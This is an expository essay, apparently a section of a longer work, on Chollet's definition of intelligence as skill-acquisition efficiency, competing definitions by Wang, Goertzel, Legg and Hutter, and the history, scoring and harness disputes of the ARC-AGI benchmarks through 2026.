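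Letting outsiders choose the games removes one bias but introduces others. Atari's designers wanted to sell cartridges, and phone games are made to entertain people in short spare moments. AI GameStore then keeps only games that a person can play in a few minutes with a keyboard and without much special knowledge, which excludes poker and campaigns that last for weeks. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their 100 games cover a small part of what people play. Skill at games, even all of them, also may not extend to running a household or a laboratory, where nobody has made sure that the problem can be solved or that progress earns points.

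Keeping test games private helps for a while. Ying and colleagues published ten of their games and kept 90 private, and they plan to add more as new games reach the charts. But they also published their method for making the games, so a developer could use it to make thousands of similar ones and train a model on them. The private games would then be new only in the sense that another CoinRun level is new. The General Game Playing Competition protects against this better because programmers finish their programs before they see the games. To get the same protection against today's models, somebody would have to keep inventing games that don't resemble the previous ones.

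## Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills

A developer who knows all 57 Atari games in advance can prepare for each of them, so adding more games may only mean more preparation. To address this problem, Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how much skill a system gains relative to the knowledge it starts with and the practice it gets.

### The argument against measuring skill alone

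Chollet's point that developers can "buy" skill is part of a longer argument:

1. A system's skill at a task depends on its priors, meaning what it knows about the task before meeting it, and on its experience, as well as on its ability to generalise.
2. Developers can supply as much of either as they like.
3. They can therefore raise a system's skill as high as they want without improving its ability to generalise.
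4. They can do this for every task they know about in advance, so high skill at many known tasks doesn't show generalisation either.

Deep Blue's skill came almost entirely from priors. Chollet imagines the opposite extreme, a program that stores every situation it has seen together with a good action. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. With enough recorded play, this program could master any video game, but more data would never help it in situations that didn't closely resemble those it had stored.

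His real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play in the team battle game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

The second step is the weakest. Developers can use a simulator to generate unlimited practice for a game, but they can't do that for every task. Chollet himself cites work in which 30 million recorded situations were too few for a neural network to learn to drive by imitation. Where nobody can get enough data, high skill is some evidence of generalisation. Still, the argument gives a good reason to report priors and experience alongside a score.

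### New to the system, or new to its developers

Chollet's four degrees of generalisation (none, local, broad and extreme) depend on how far the test cases differ from those seen before. New MNIST digits and new CoinRun levels test only local generalisation, because they come from a known source. Learning a related game that nobody prepared the system for would test broad generalisation. In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad degree, but today's general-purpose models have made that judgement out of date.

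He compares these degrees to psychologists' hierarchy of human abilities, which has skill at single tests at the bottom, broad abilities in the middle and the general factor at the top. The comparison is only an analogy, since psychologists found the general factor in correlations between people's scores, while the degrees describe how new a task is.

Chollet's stricter standard, developer-aware generalisation, requires tasks to be new to the developers as well as to the system. He points out that this amounts to treating the developers as part of the system.

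For people, evolution plays the role of the developer. Humans also meet the stricter standard, because they can learn linear algebra and the piano, which played no part in their ancestors' lives while the human brain was evolving.

### The formula

Chollet distinguishes a learning system from the skill program it produces, and attributes intelligence to the system and skill to the program. During training, the system receives examples of a task, responds and gets feedback. It then produces a fixed program for that one task, which a tester runs on new cases. For instance, a method for training game-playing networks would be the system, and a finished chess network would be its skill program.

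The tester first chooses a scope, the set of tasks to include, then gives each task a value and sets the level of skill that counts as solving it. The remaining quantities are calculated by comparing the lengths of programs. Let S be the shortest program that reaches the required skill on the test cases. H(S) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X. If X contains most of S, H(S | X) is small.

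**Generalisation difficulty** is the share of S still missing when one has both the initial system and T, the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples:

difficulty = H(S | T, initial system) ÷ H(S)

Chollet's wording describes this as the share that T and the initial system explain, but his formula gives the share they leave unexplained.

Suppose the task is to label points on a line, and the training examples are −0.75, labelled "no", and 0.15, labelled "yes". A very short program fits both by answering "yes" to positive numbers. If the test point is −0.1 and the right label is "yes", that program fails, but a longer one that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds. The more the short program has to change to handle the test, the greater the difficulty.

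**Priors** are the share of S that the system supplies before training:

priors = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] ÷ H(S)

**Experience** adds up, over every step of training, how much the new data could have shortened the missing part of S if the system had made perfect use of them:

experience = Σ<sub>steps</sub> [H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data)] ÷ H(S)

Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to a system's priors, and noise adds nothing to its experience. Repetition counts as experience only if the system still has something to learn from it. If a fast learner absorbs a lesson in ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred, the last ninety steps count as experience only for the slow learner.

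For each task, the contribution to intelligence is

value × skill × difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Chollet averages the ratio over the courses of training the system might go through, counting it as zero when the system never reaches the required skill. He then averages these averages over all tasks in the scope.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The difficulty is 0.8 for both systems, and value and skill are each set to 1.

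| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Bits missing, given T and the initial system | 800 | 800 |
| Priors | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| Experience | 300 bits | 1,500 bits |
| Priors + experience, as a share of 1,000 bits | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) | **2** | **0.5** |

The first system is four times as efficient. The second system's experience contains more bits than the solution because it had to repeat the same lessons. The first needed only 400 bits about S because it doesn't have to find S itself, and a longer program that passes the test is enough. Neither system's priors could have exceeded 200 bits, because otherwise fewer than 800 bits would have been missing. If the first system reached the required skill in only a quarter of its possible courses of training, its score would fall to 0.5, the same as the second's.

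As Chollet intended, a system that already contains the finished solution scores zero, however well it performs, because nothing is missing and the difficulty is therefore zero. Less desirably, the score is also zero whenever the simplest rule that fits the training examples is right. A system that saw 2, 4, 6, 8 and correctly continued with 10 would score zero. Chollet defends this by saying that intelligence means preparing for an uncertain future, which takes more than fitting a curve to the past. But finding the simplest rule can be extremely hard, as the two trillion programs needed for one C-test series show, and the formula ignores this difficulty because it doesn't count computation.

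### Limited knowledge, time and computing power

Chollet measures how efficiently a system uses information. He notes that one might also want a system to limit computation, time, energy and risk, but leaves these out of his formula. Earlier definitions gave priority to some of them.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2019) defines intelligence as a system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources", a definition he first published in 1995. It places three conditions on the system. The system is finite, so its memory and speed are roughly fixed. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, so it can't refuse a task merely because the task is unfamiliar or conflicts with its beliefs.

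On this definition, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as an animal's instinct or a program that always sorts a list the same way. Wang acknowledges that a fixed ability often works better in a stable environment. He also counts a reasonable attempt to learn from the past as adaptation, even if it fails because the future turns out differently. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) replied that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role. That seems right for comparing systems, since the definition describes a way of working but doesn't provide a scale.

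Legg and Hutter rejected including resource limits. Wang answers that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, at least implicitly, and that people don't usually regard checking every possibility as an intelligent way to solve a problem. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) offers a compromise that keeps Υ, the universal intelligence measure, but caps the computation for each action or changes the weights to account for running time.

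In *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2010) replaced the formula's fixed simplicity weights with whatever distribution of environments and goals the tester considers relevant. An agent's average success over this distribution is its pragmatic general intelligence. He also defined efficient pragmatic general intelligence, which divides the agent's success at each goal by the computing resources used. An agent with a success of 0.8 using 4 units of computation scores 0.2 on this measure, while one with a success of 0.6 using 2 units scores 0.3, so the less successful agent scores higher.

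The division is a problem because a trivial program that earned 0.01 with a thousandth of a unit would score 10 and beat both. Chollet largely avoids this by comparing systems only after they reach the same level of skill. Goertzel's later *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) mentions another solution, which is to treat success and low resource use as separate aims instead of combining them into one number.

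Goertzel measures breadth separately, by how evenly an agent's success (per unit of computation) is spread over different contexts. With eight equally weighted contexts, an agent that does equally well in all eight gets the maximum of 3 bits, and one that succeeds in only one gets 0. An agent that is equally bad at all eight also gets 3 bits, so interpreting breadth requires knowing the level of success too.

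### Where Chollet departs from Legg and Hutter

Fast learning raises the score under both definitions, but they differ most in how they treat what a system knows at the start. Υ depends only on what an agent does, so built-in knowledge raises the score if it helps the agent earn reward. In Chollet's formula, relevant built-in knowledge lowers the score by increasing the denominator, and can lower it further by reducing the difficulty. The enormous table of AIXI's actions would score near the maximum on Υ, but under Chollet's definition it would get nothing for any task whose solution it already contained.

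Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child, who learns quickly but makes mistakes that an adult knows to avoid, is as intelligent as the adult. They treat this as a question of how soon an agent has to succeed. Under Chollet's definition, a tester would count the adult's extra knowledge as priors and measure how much practice each person needed to reach the same level of skill.

The definitions also use program length for different purposes. Legg and Hutter use it to decide how much each environment matters. Chollet leaves that decision to the tester and uses program length to measure how much of a solution a system already has.

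Finally, he rejects measuring all intelligence on one absolute scale. Like LeCun, he argues that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple rule of always going next to the farthest point. He therefore thinks a claim of general intelligence needs a stated scope, and recommends using the range of tasks that people can learn.

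### Measuring efficiency without the formula

Nobody can calculate these program lengths exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Υ. Changing the reference machine also changes them by up to a constant, which matters most when solutions are short. Chollet hoped researchers would find usable approximations, but his practical advice doesn't depend on them. He recommends choosing tasks that both systems being compared can learn, setting a level of skill, making sure the systems start with similar knowledge, and comparing how much practice each needs to reach that level.

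For example, a tester could measure how much practice an AI trained on Dota 2 needs to reach a given standard at League of Legends, a game of the same type. The developers must not know which game the tester will use. An easier version would keep the same game but add new characters, which a strong human player can often use well on the first attempt.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that learning efficiency assumes a constant rate of learning, and that many things people learn have no definite endpoint. Chollet's formula adds up experience step by step, so it doesn't require a constant rate. But the ranking can depend on where the tester sets the standard. Suppose one system needs 10 hours of practice to win 60% of its games and 1,000 hours to win 90%, while another needs 50 hours to reach 60% and 200 to reach 90%. The first system is more efficient if the standard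 is 60%, but the second is more efficient if it is 90%. A tester can show this by reporting the whole learning curve.

Making sure that systems start with similar knowledge is much harder. Chollet acknowledges that measuring priors in full would generally be impractical. A trained neural network stores what it knows in a huge collection of numbers, and nobody can tell how many bits of it are relevant to a particular task. For a language model, everything learned from text before the test counts as priors. The size of the training text doesn't measure these priors, because the formula counts only information relevant to the solution. Unfamiliar tasks make it less likely that the model has seen the answers, but it may still know a great deal that helps.

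It is also unclear which priors should count. Chollet distinguishes innate reflexes, innate knowledge about the world and innate ways of learning. He thinks a fair test should control for the knowledge but not for the ways of learning, because the ways of learning are the intelligence being measured. Yet his formula counts whatever the initial system contributes to the solution as a prior, including its learning method. He concedes that the boundary between knowledge and ways of learning is fluid, and that the brain's machinery for navigating in two dimensions could count as either.

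The same difficulty applies to people, because evolution shaped their brains before they learned anything. Chollet relies on Core Knowledge, a theory from developmental psychology that humans are born with basic assumptions about objects, agents that pursue goals, small numbers, and simple geometry. A critic could say that these assumptions summarise the experience of countless ancestors, and that people would look far less efficient if that experience were counted.

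Chollet replies that natural selection passes very little information into genes, and only about features of the world that stay the same for a long time, and that humans share most of this knowledge with other animals. This is a good reason to doubt that people are born knowing how to do modern tasks, but testers still can't work out from it how much inherited knowledge to count. Even a little information could help a lot if it improves how an animal learns. Wang avoids this calculation by counting only adaptation within a system's lifetime. Anyone who then compares a child with a neural network has to decide whether the network's earlier training corresponds to human evolution or to the child's upbringing.

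### Human tasks and useful skill

Choosing human tasks builds in a human bias, which Chollet accepts openly. A system that quickly mastered problems no person could understand would get no credit for it. Wang warns that a definition shouldn't be so centred on humans that it rules out other kinds of intelligence. Chollet's formula meets that condition, because a tester could give it a different scope. His recommended scope suits testing whether a machine learns as well as a person does, but a low score wouldn't show that the machine was unintelligent at other things.

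*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related worry that the approach could end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. This criticism applies to ARC, the puzzle test Chollet published with his definition. The definition itself doesn't mention puzzles, and the Dota 2 test would be another way to apply it.

Chollet accepts that many users will care only about skill, wherever it came from. Someone who needs a contract checked has no reason to prefer a model trained on less legal text. Chollet thinks efficiency matters when a system has to handle situations its makers didn't plan for. It does, but knowledge helps there too, and a model trained on a very wide range of text may seldom meet a task for which none of its knowledge is useful. That model could be the better choice even if it learns less efficiently than another.

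This is a reason to measure both, and it fits Chollet's own position, since he doesn't present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes a similar view. One of its speakers doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

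## The ARC-AGI tests, from static puzzles to unexplained games

In 2019, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), later renamed ARC-AGI, along with his definition of intelligence. Nobody can use the test to calculate his formula, but it follows his practical advice because its tasks are unfamiliar, need little prior knowledge and come with only a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he founded with Mike Knoop, now runs the test and has released two more versions. By November 2026, the best AI systems were close to full marks on all three. They may have become better at handling new tasks in general or only at ARC.

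### One puzzle

Each puzzle has a few demonstration pairs, typically three. Each pair consists of an input grid and an output grid of coloured cells, both no larger than 30 by 30. One hidden rule turns every input into its output. The test-taker then gets a new input and has two attempts to produce the right output.

Here is an invented puzzle of this kind. In the first demonstration, the input shows a blue frame on a black background, with one red cell inside and one green cell outside. In the output, red fills the frame. In the second demonstration, the cell inside is yellow, the cell outside is red, and yellow fills the frame in the output. The test input has two blue frames, one with a green cell inside and the other with a red cell.

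Most people would fill one frame with green and the other with red. The first demonstration also fits the rule "fill every frame with red", but the second does not. Neither demonstration has two frames, so the solver must work out that each frame goes with its own cell.

That takes some background assumptions, such as that a ring of blue cells is a single object with an inside and an outside. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) says that the puzzles require only such Core Knowledge, which children typically have before age four. No puzzle depends on language or facts about the world. The foundation publishes hundreds of training puzzles so that systems can learn the assumptions beforehand, and it takes its official scores from private puzzles. People wrote each puzzle by hand and gave it a different rule to stop developers from preparing for it.

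### Results on the static puzzles

Two people who tried the first version's private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Programs did very badly for years. In a 2020 contest with 913 teams, the winner solved about 20% of the puzzles, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winning program searched by brute force through combinations of hand-written grid operations for ones that fitted the demonstrations.

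*ARC-AGI-2* (2025) puts the best score in early 2024 at about 34%, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. The language models themselves did far worse, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024). GPT-4o could discuss almost any subject, so a model can evidently hold an ordinary conversation without the abilities the puzzles require.

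Scores rose quickly once systems began to adapt during the test. Some contestants used test-time training, in which a network continues training on the demonstrations in each puzzle it tries to solve, and the best of them reached 55.5%. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, which are meant for that purpose. Chollet, who had long doubted that bigger language models would be enough to solve the puzzles, called the result a surprising and important jump in ability.

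The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 three months later. The format is the same, but a puzzle may have several rules that apply in sequence, or symbols whose meaning the solver has to work out. People took about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, at launch, language models without reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits. Two to ten untrained people tried each puzzle and at least two of them solved it, but this doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all.

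AI systems nearly solved the new version in little more than a year. In the 2025 contest the winning team, NVARC, reached 24% with a fairly small language model trained on generated puzzles. By late 2025 the company Poetiq had built a harness that made Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers, which raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

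The foundation announced the results of its 2026 contests on 4 December. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. Under the terms in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the $275,000 Grand Prize went to the best write-up of a solution, judged on six criteria, while a separate bonus rewarded scores of at least 85%. Chen also won the Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

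### Small programs that only solve grids

Some of the most interesting results came from programs with much lower scores. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million adjustable numbers, or parameters, compared with 4 billion in NVARC's network. The model drafts the output grid and then improves it in up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% on the second.

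CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, has 76,000 parameters and is not trained before the test. It starts from random settings for each puzzle and spends about 20 minutes looking for a network that gives a short description of that puzzle, on the principle that a short description will have captured the rule. It solved 20% of a set of puzzles from the first version of ARC-AGI. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used a program with no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the second version for a small fraction of a cent per puzzle.

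None of these programs can hold a conversation, and the two networks can only solve grids. Yet the Tiny Recursive Model scored nine times as high as GPT-4o on the first version, much as Sanghi and Dowe's keyword program could match people on IQ tests. A high ARC score therefore doesn't show that a system can do much else. The puzzles' designers assumed that a solver would need a general ability to infer rules, but these programs have either a very narrow version of that ability or a substitute for it.

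On Chollet's definition, though, these programs deserve more credit than their scores suggest, because they start with so little knowledge. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, and it scored about the same as the Tiny Recursive Model. Vakde considers the benchmark still unsaturated as a test of learning from little data, if language models and systems trained on masses of artificial puzzles are excluded. This is fair, because the official score counts only correct answers, and a system gets the same mark whether it learned from a thousand puzzles or from a large part of the internet.

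### Signs that models already knew the format

The foundation expected its private puzzles to prevent memorisation, and they did stop developers from training a model on the exact puzzles in the test. But developers can still train it on very similar ones. The model writes new puzzles, attempts them, checks the answers with a program, and learns from the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle is seldom very different from one the model has trained on.

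The foundation believes this happened with both static versions, "either incidentally or intentionally". Its published evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Testers give a model each grid as rows of digits that stand for colours. The prompt didn't mention ARC or explain which digit meant which colour, but the model's reasoning included the line "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which uses ARC's colour code correctly.

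The model must have learned that code in training, since nothing about the digit 3 suggests green. But the code appears wherever people discuss ARC online, and Google was free to use the public training puzzles. The line therefore shows that ARC material was well represented in the training data, but not how much of it there was or how many points it added to the model's score. Nor does the colour code establish that models practised on millions of artificial puzzles, though this is plausible, particularly as NVARC had openly done something similar on a smaller scale.

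The Decoder took a less charitable view in the headline of *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025), and later added to the article that Poetiq had reached 75% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Chollet and his colleagues blame optimisation only partly. They accept that reasoning models can adapt to tasks they haven't seen and consider this real progress, but argue that the models do it only in areas where they already have a lot of knowledge. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that designers who want to test generalisation must now make their private tasks different in kind from the published examples.

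### 135 games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaced the puzzles with 135 small games that come with no explanation of the rules, controls or goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reactions don't help.

The designer of a static puzzle chooses demonstrations that reveal the rule, but in these games the player has to gather its own evidence. It might learn that pressing a key moves a square, then that the square stops at grey cells, and later that touching a certain shape changes the square's colour. It also has to guess what counts as winning. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

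As before, the designers used only Core Knowledge. They avoided letters, numbers, pictures of real things such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". They divided the games into three sets:

- 25 public games, which show people what the test is like and are deliberately easier
- 55 semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test companies' models over the internet, at a small risk of leaks
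- 55 fully private games for the annual contest

In ARC-AGI-2, the public puzzles outnumbered the private ones by about ten to one. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 use many mechanics that don't appear in the public ones, so practising on the public games should help less.

Each game had to differ from existing video games and from the others in the collection. For the second requirement, the designers regarded two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If each game takes a 400-line program to solve, for example, they are too similar if a program of 400 lines or fewer can solve both. This is a sensible use of the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity, but a lenient one. The two games would pass if the shortest program for both had 440 lines, although their solutions would have 90% of their code in common.

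The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid participants at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Ten people attempted each game without instructions, and the designers considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. A typical attempt lasted seven or eight minutes. The designers also ran programs that pressed keys at random, to make sure nobody could get far by luck.

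### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took and uses the middle person as the human baseline. When there is an even number of people, it takes whichever of the middle two needed more actions. The level score is then

(human actions ÷ agent's actions)<sup>2</sup>.

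An agent that matches the baseline on a level scores 1, one that takes twice as many actions scores 0.25, and one that takes ten times as many scores 0.01. An agent that never finishes the level scores 0. Each level is weighted by its number, so the third counts three times as much as the first.

Suppose a game has five levels and the human baseline is 10 actions on each. An agent completes the first four in 10, 10, 20 and 20 actions and fails the fifth.

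| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | **4.75** |

The agent scores 4.75 ÷ 15, or about 32%, even though it finished four of the five levels. Without the squaring, it would score 43%. An agent can earn slightly more than full marks on a level by beating the baseline, which can make up for a slower level, but its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. The final score is the average over all the games.

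The foundation squares the ratio to penalise trial and error. In a 2025 preview contest, the two best entries explored as much of each game as they could, hoping to find a winning sequence. The first-place entry scored 12.58%.

A person who finishes every level with about 40% more actions than the baseline scores 50%, so that score doesn't mean an agent is half as good as a typical person. Each level's baseline also excludes people who didn't finish it. Using the foundation's logs, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had a reason to want a low human figure, but the scoring rules make a figure of about that size believable.

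The foundation says that counting actions covers several resources at once, including data, time, computation and risk. It covers data and risk fairly well, but not computation, because the rules don't count reasoning between moves. An agent that considers a thousand possible moves before making one has used only one action.

### From below 1% to 100%

At release in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models on the semi-private games, with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

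In early July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this "scandalous" for a model that could help settle open problems in mathematics. Two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%.

Then in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its reasoning preserved. According to Faisal, it scored 70.3% with the standard harness, below Claude Fable 5.2's 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with one harness and 49.8% with the other.

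The annual contest is harder in one respect, because entries must run offline and their makers must publish the code. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56%, and Fields Model came second. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 remains unclaimed.

### The harness dispute

A language model needs another program to show it the game's grid, pass on its moves and control what information it keeps between turns. For its official scores, the foundation originally wanted that program to do as little as possible. The program gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and returned each reply to the model on the next turn.

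Developers can build their own understanding of the games into a harness, and the score then partly measures the developers' intelligence. As an extreme case, the foundation published a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also hired researchers to build more general harnesses, using three of the public games, and found that these helped a lot in some games and not at all in others. With a harness from a team at Duke University, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game but stayed at 0% in another. The foundation compared its official test to testing a person who walks into the test centre knowing nothing about the games, and argued that a future general AI wouldn't need anyone to prepare it for a new task.

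OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results and found that much of its confusion came from the official harness. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work the game out again every turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning, and it had the model summarise the record when it grew too long instead of losing the beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI stressed that it uses both settings in its ordinary products.

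OpenAI's argument is stronger. The foundation objected to harnesses that contain knowledge of ARC, and a setting that preserves a model's reasoning contains none. The comparison with a person at the test centre also supports OpenAI, since people there could remember why they had made their earlier moves. The foundation's objection applies much better to Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program and test that program against what happens. The team reported scores only on the public games, and they reran the weakest games with another model or setting and kept the better result.

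OpenAI's figures were also for the public games. In September the foundation supplied the missing results for the semi-private games by running GPT-6 Astra on them with and without the provider adapter, the harness that keeps the model's reasoning. It ran the model each way at six settings for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
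| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort makes little difference with the adapter but a large difference with the standard harness, presumably because the model then has to work out the game again on every move.

The foundation now publishes both results for each model. It still holds that a future general AI should be able to pass with the standard harness, where it must decide for itself what to write down, and it values testing every company's models under the same conditions. Deciding what to write down is a reasonable thing to measure, but it is a slightly different ability from learning a game. We could learn something about people with severe amnesia from how well they use a notebook, but we wouldn't normally test whether they can learn a game that way.

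Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The choice of harness can change an ARC-AGI-3 score by 30 points or more, so a score quoted without the harness is incomplete.

### A prediction that failed

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected the number of actions to keep separating people from machines, because an AI system that finished a game would probably need much more exploration than a person. The foundation acknowledges that this was wrong. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. The foundation found that leading models tend either to miss how a game works or to grasp it and then play about as efficiently as people do.

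The replays suggest that Astra did it by writing itself notes in a private shorthand, which listed the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned. One note recorded the turn number and the player's coordinates, and that the player was facing west and carrying nothing.

This result matters more than the 99.9%, because earlier systems such as Agent57 needed far more practice than people, while in these games a machine learned from less experience than the typical person who succeeded.

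But Chollet's measure also accounts for priors, and the model had far more of them than the people at the test centre did. The designers avoided words and familiar symbols, but they couldn't exclude all the prior knowledge that might help, such as having read about thousands of other games or knowing how to track a changing situation in code.

The comparison also leaves out computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and it estimates the electricity equivalent of a person's brain activity at well under a cent. The machine's costs will probably fall, and a user with a valuable problem may not mind them, but they show that the machine is efficient only in the resource that the score measures.

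### What saturation shows

The main evidence that ARC measured something real is the timing of the gains in scores. Language models grew enormously between 2020 and 2024 and became much better at most other tests, but they made almost no progress on ARC. Scores rose sharply when reasoning models appeared, and those models soon proved far more useful for work such as programming. Chollet and his colleagues claim that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to pinpoint this change. That is hard to verify, but if scores rise with a new method and not with scale alone, the test is at least measuring something specific.

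A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence of general ability when it comes from a general-purpose model than from a system built for the contest. Chen's entry, built for the contest, scored 91.25%, and GPT-6.2, which also writes software and answers legal questions, scored 95.8%. For the same reason, a general-purpose model's chess is better evidence of general ability than that of Deep Blue, which was built only to play chess.

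However, a fixed format gives developers a definite target. Four leading companies reported ARC scores when they released models in 2025, so they had an incentive to raise those scores. People outside those companies can't check whether a model has practised on thousands of games made to resemble ARC-AGI-3. The foundation's report on GPT-6 Astra mentions no slip like Gemini's colour code, but such a slip would now be harder to catch, because the adapter preserves the model's reasoning in a form the foundation can't read.

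Changing the test format gives some evidence of how far the gains extend. These scores come from the foundation's results list and are for models released between July and November 2026. The harness may differ between ARC-AGI-3 scores.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
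| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 scored 7.8% on the games, although it had nearly mastered the static puzzles. That figure was too low because the model's reasoning was discarded, but even with its reasoning kept, it scored only 38.3% on the easier public set. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and about 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. A high score on one version was therefore a poor guide to the score on the next, although both are supposed to measure the ability to handle novelty.

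That counts against reading any single version as a measure of general intelligence, but it doesn't show that the gains were fake. Working out a rule from chosen examples is a real ability, and so is finding out how an unfamiliar game works, and models acquired them at different times. They may, however, have acquired each one only by practising for the test. If so, a model's success on ARC-AGI-3 should bring no improvement on interactive tasks nobody prepared it for. A tester could check this with new games in a different format, played before any developer had seen them.

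According to Faisal, the foundation cites mathematics as outside support for its games, saying that AI's recent proofs, including that of the Riemann hypothesis, draw on the same abilities, such as planning, memory and exploration. The proofs are weak evidence that the games measure what made them possible, because although they certainly did not come from training on coloured grids, much else about the models improved in the same months.

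The foundation doesn't claim that the winners are generally intelligent. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this in September when GPT-6 Astra saturated it. The foundation had taken this position in advance, whereas critics of Deep Blue could be accused of changing their standard after it won. It pointed out that the games, unlike most of the real world, have a narrow format, predictable mechanics and definite goals. It also describes its tests as measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, so a perfect score shows only that this test no longer detects a gap.

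ARC-AGI-4 is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will be about invention, with tasks that require new ideas. Scoring it will be much harder than scoring ARC-AGI-3, where the designers knew how to win every game and could count the moves a person needed. They will have no correct answer or human baseline for an idea that nobody has had yet.

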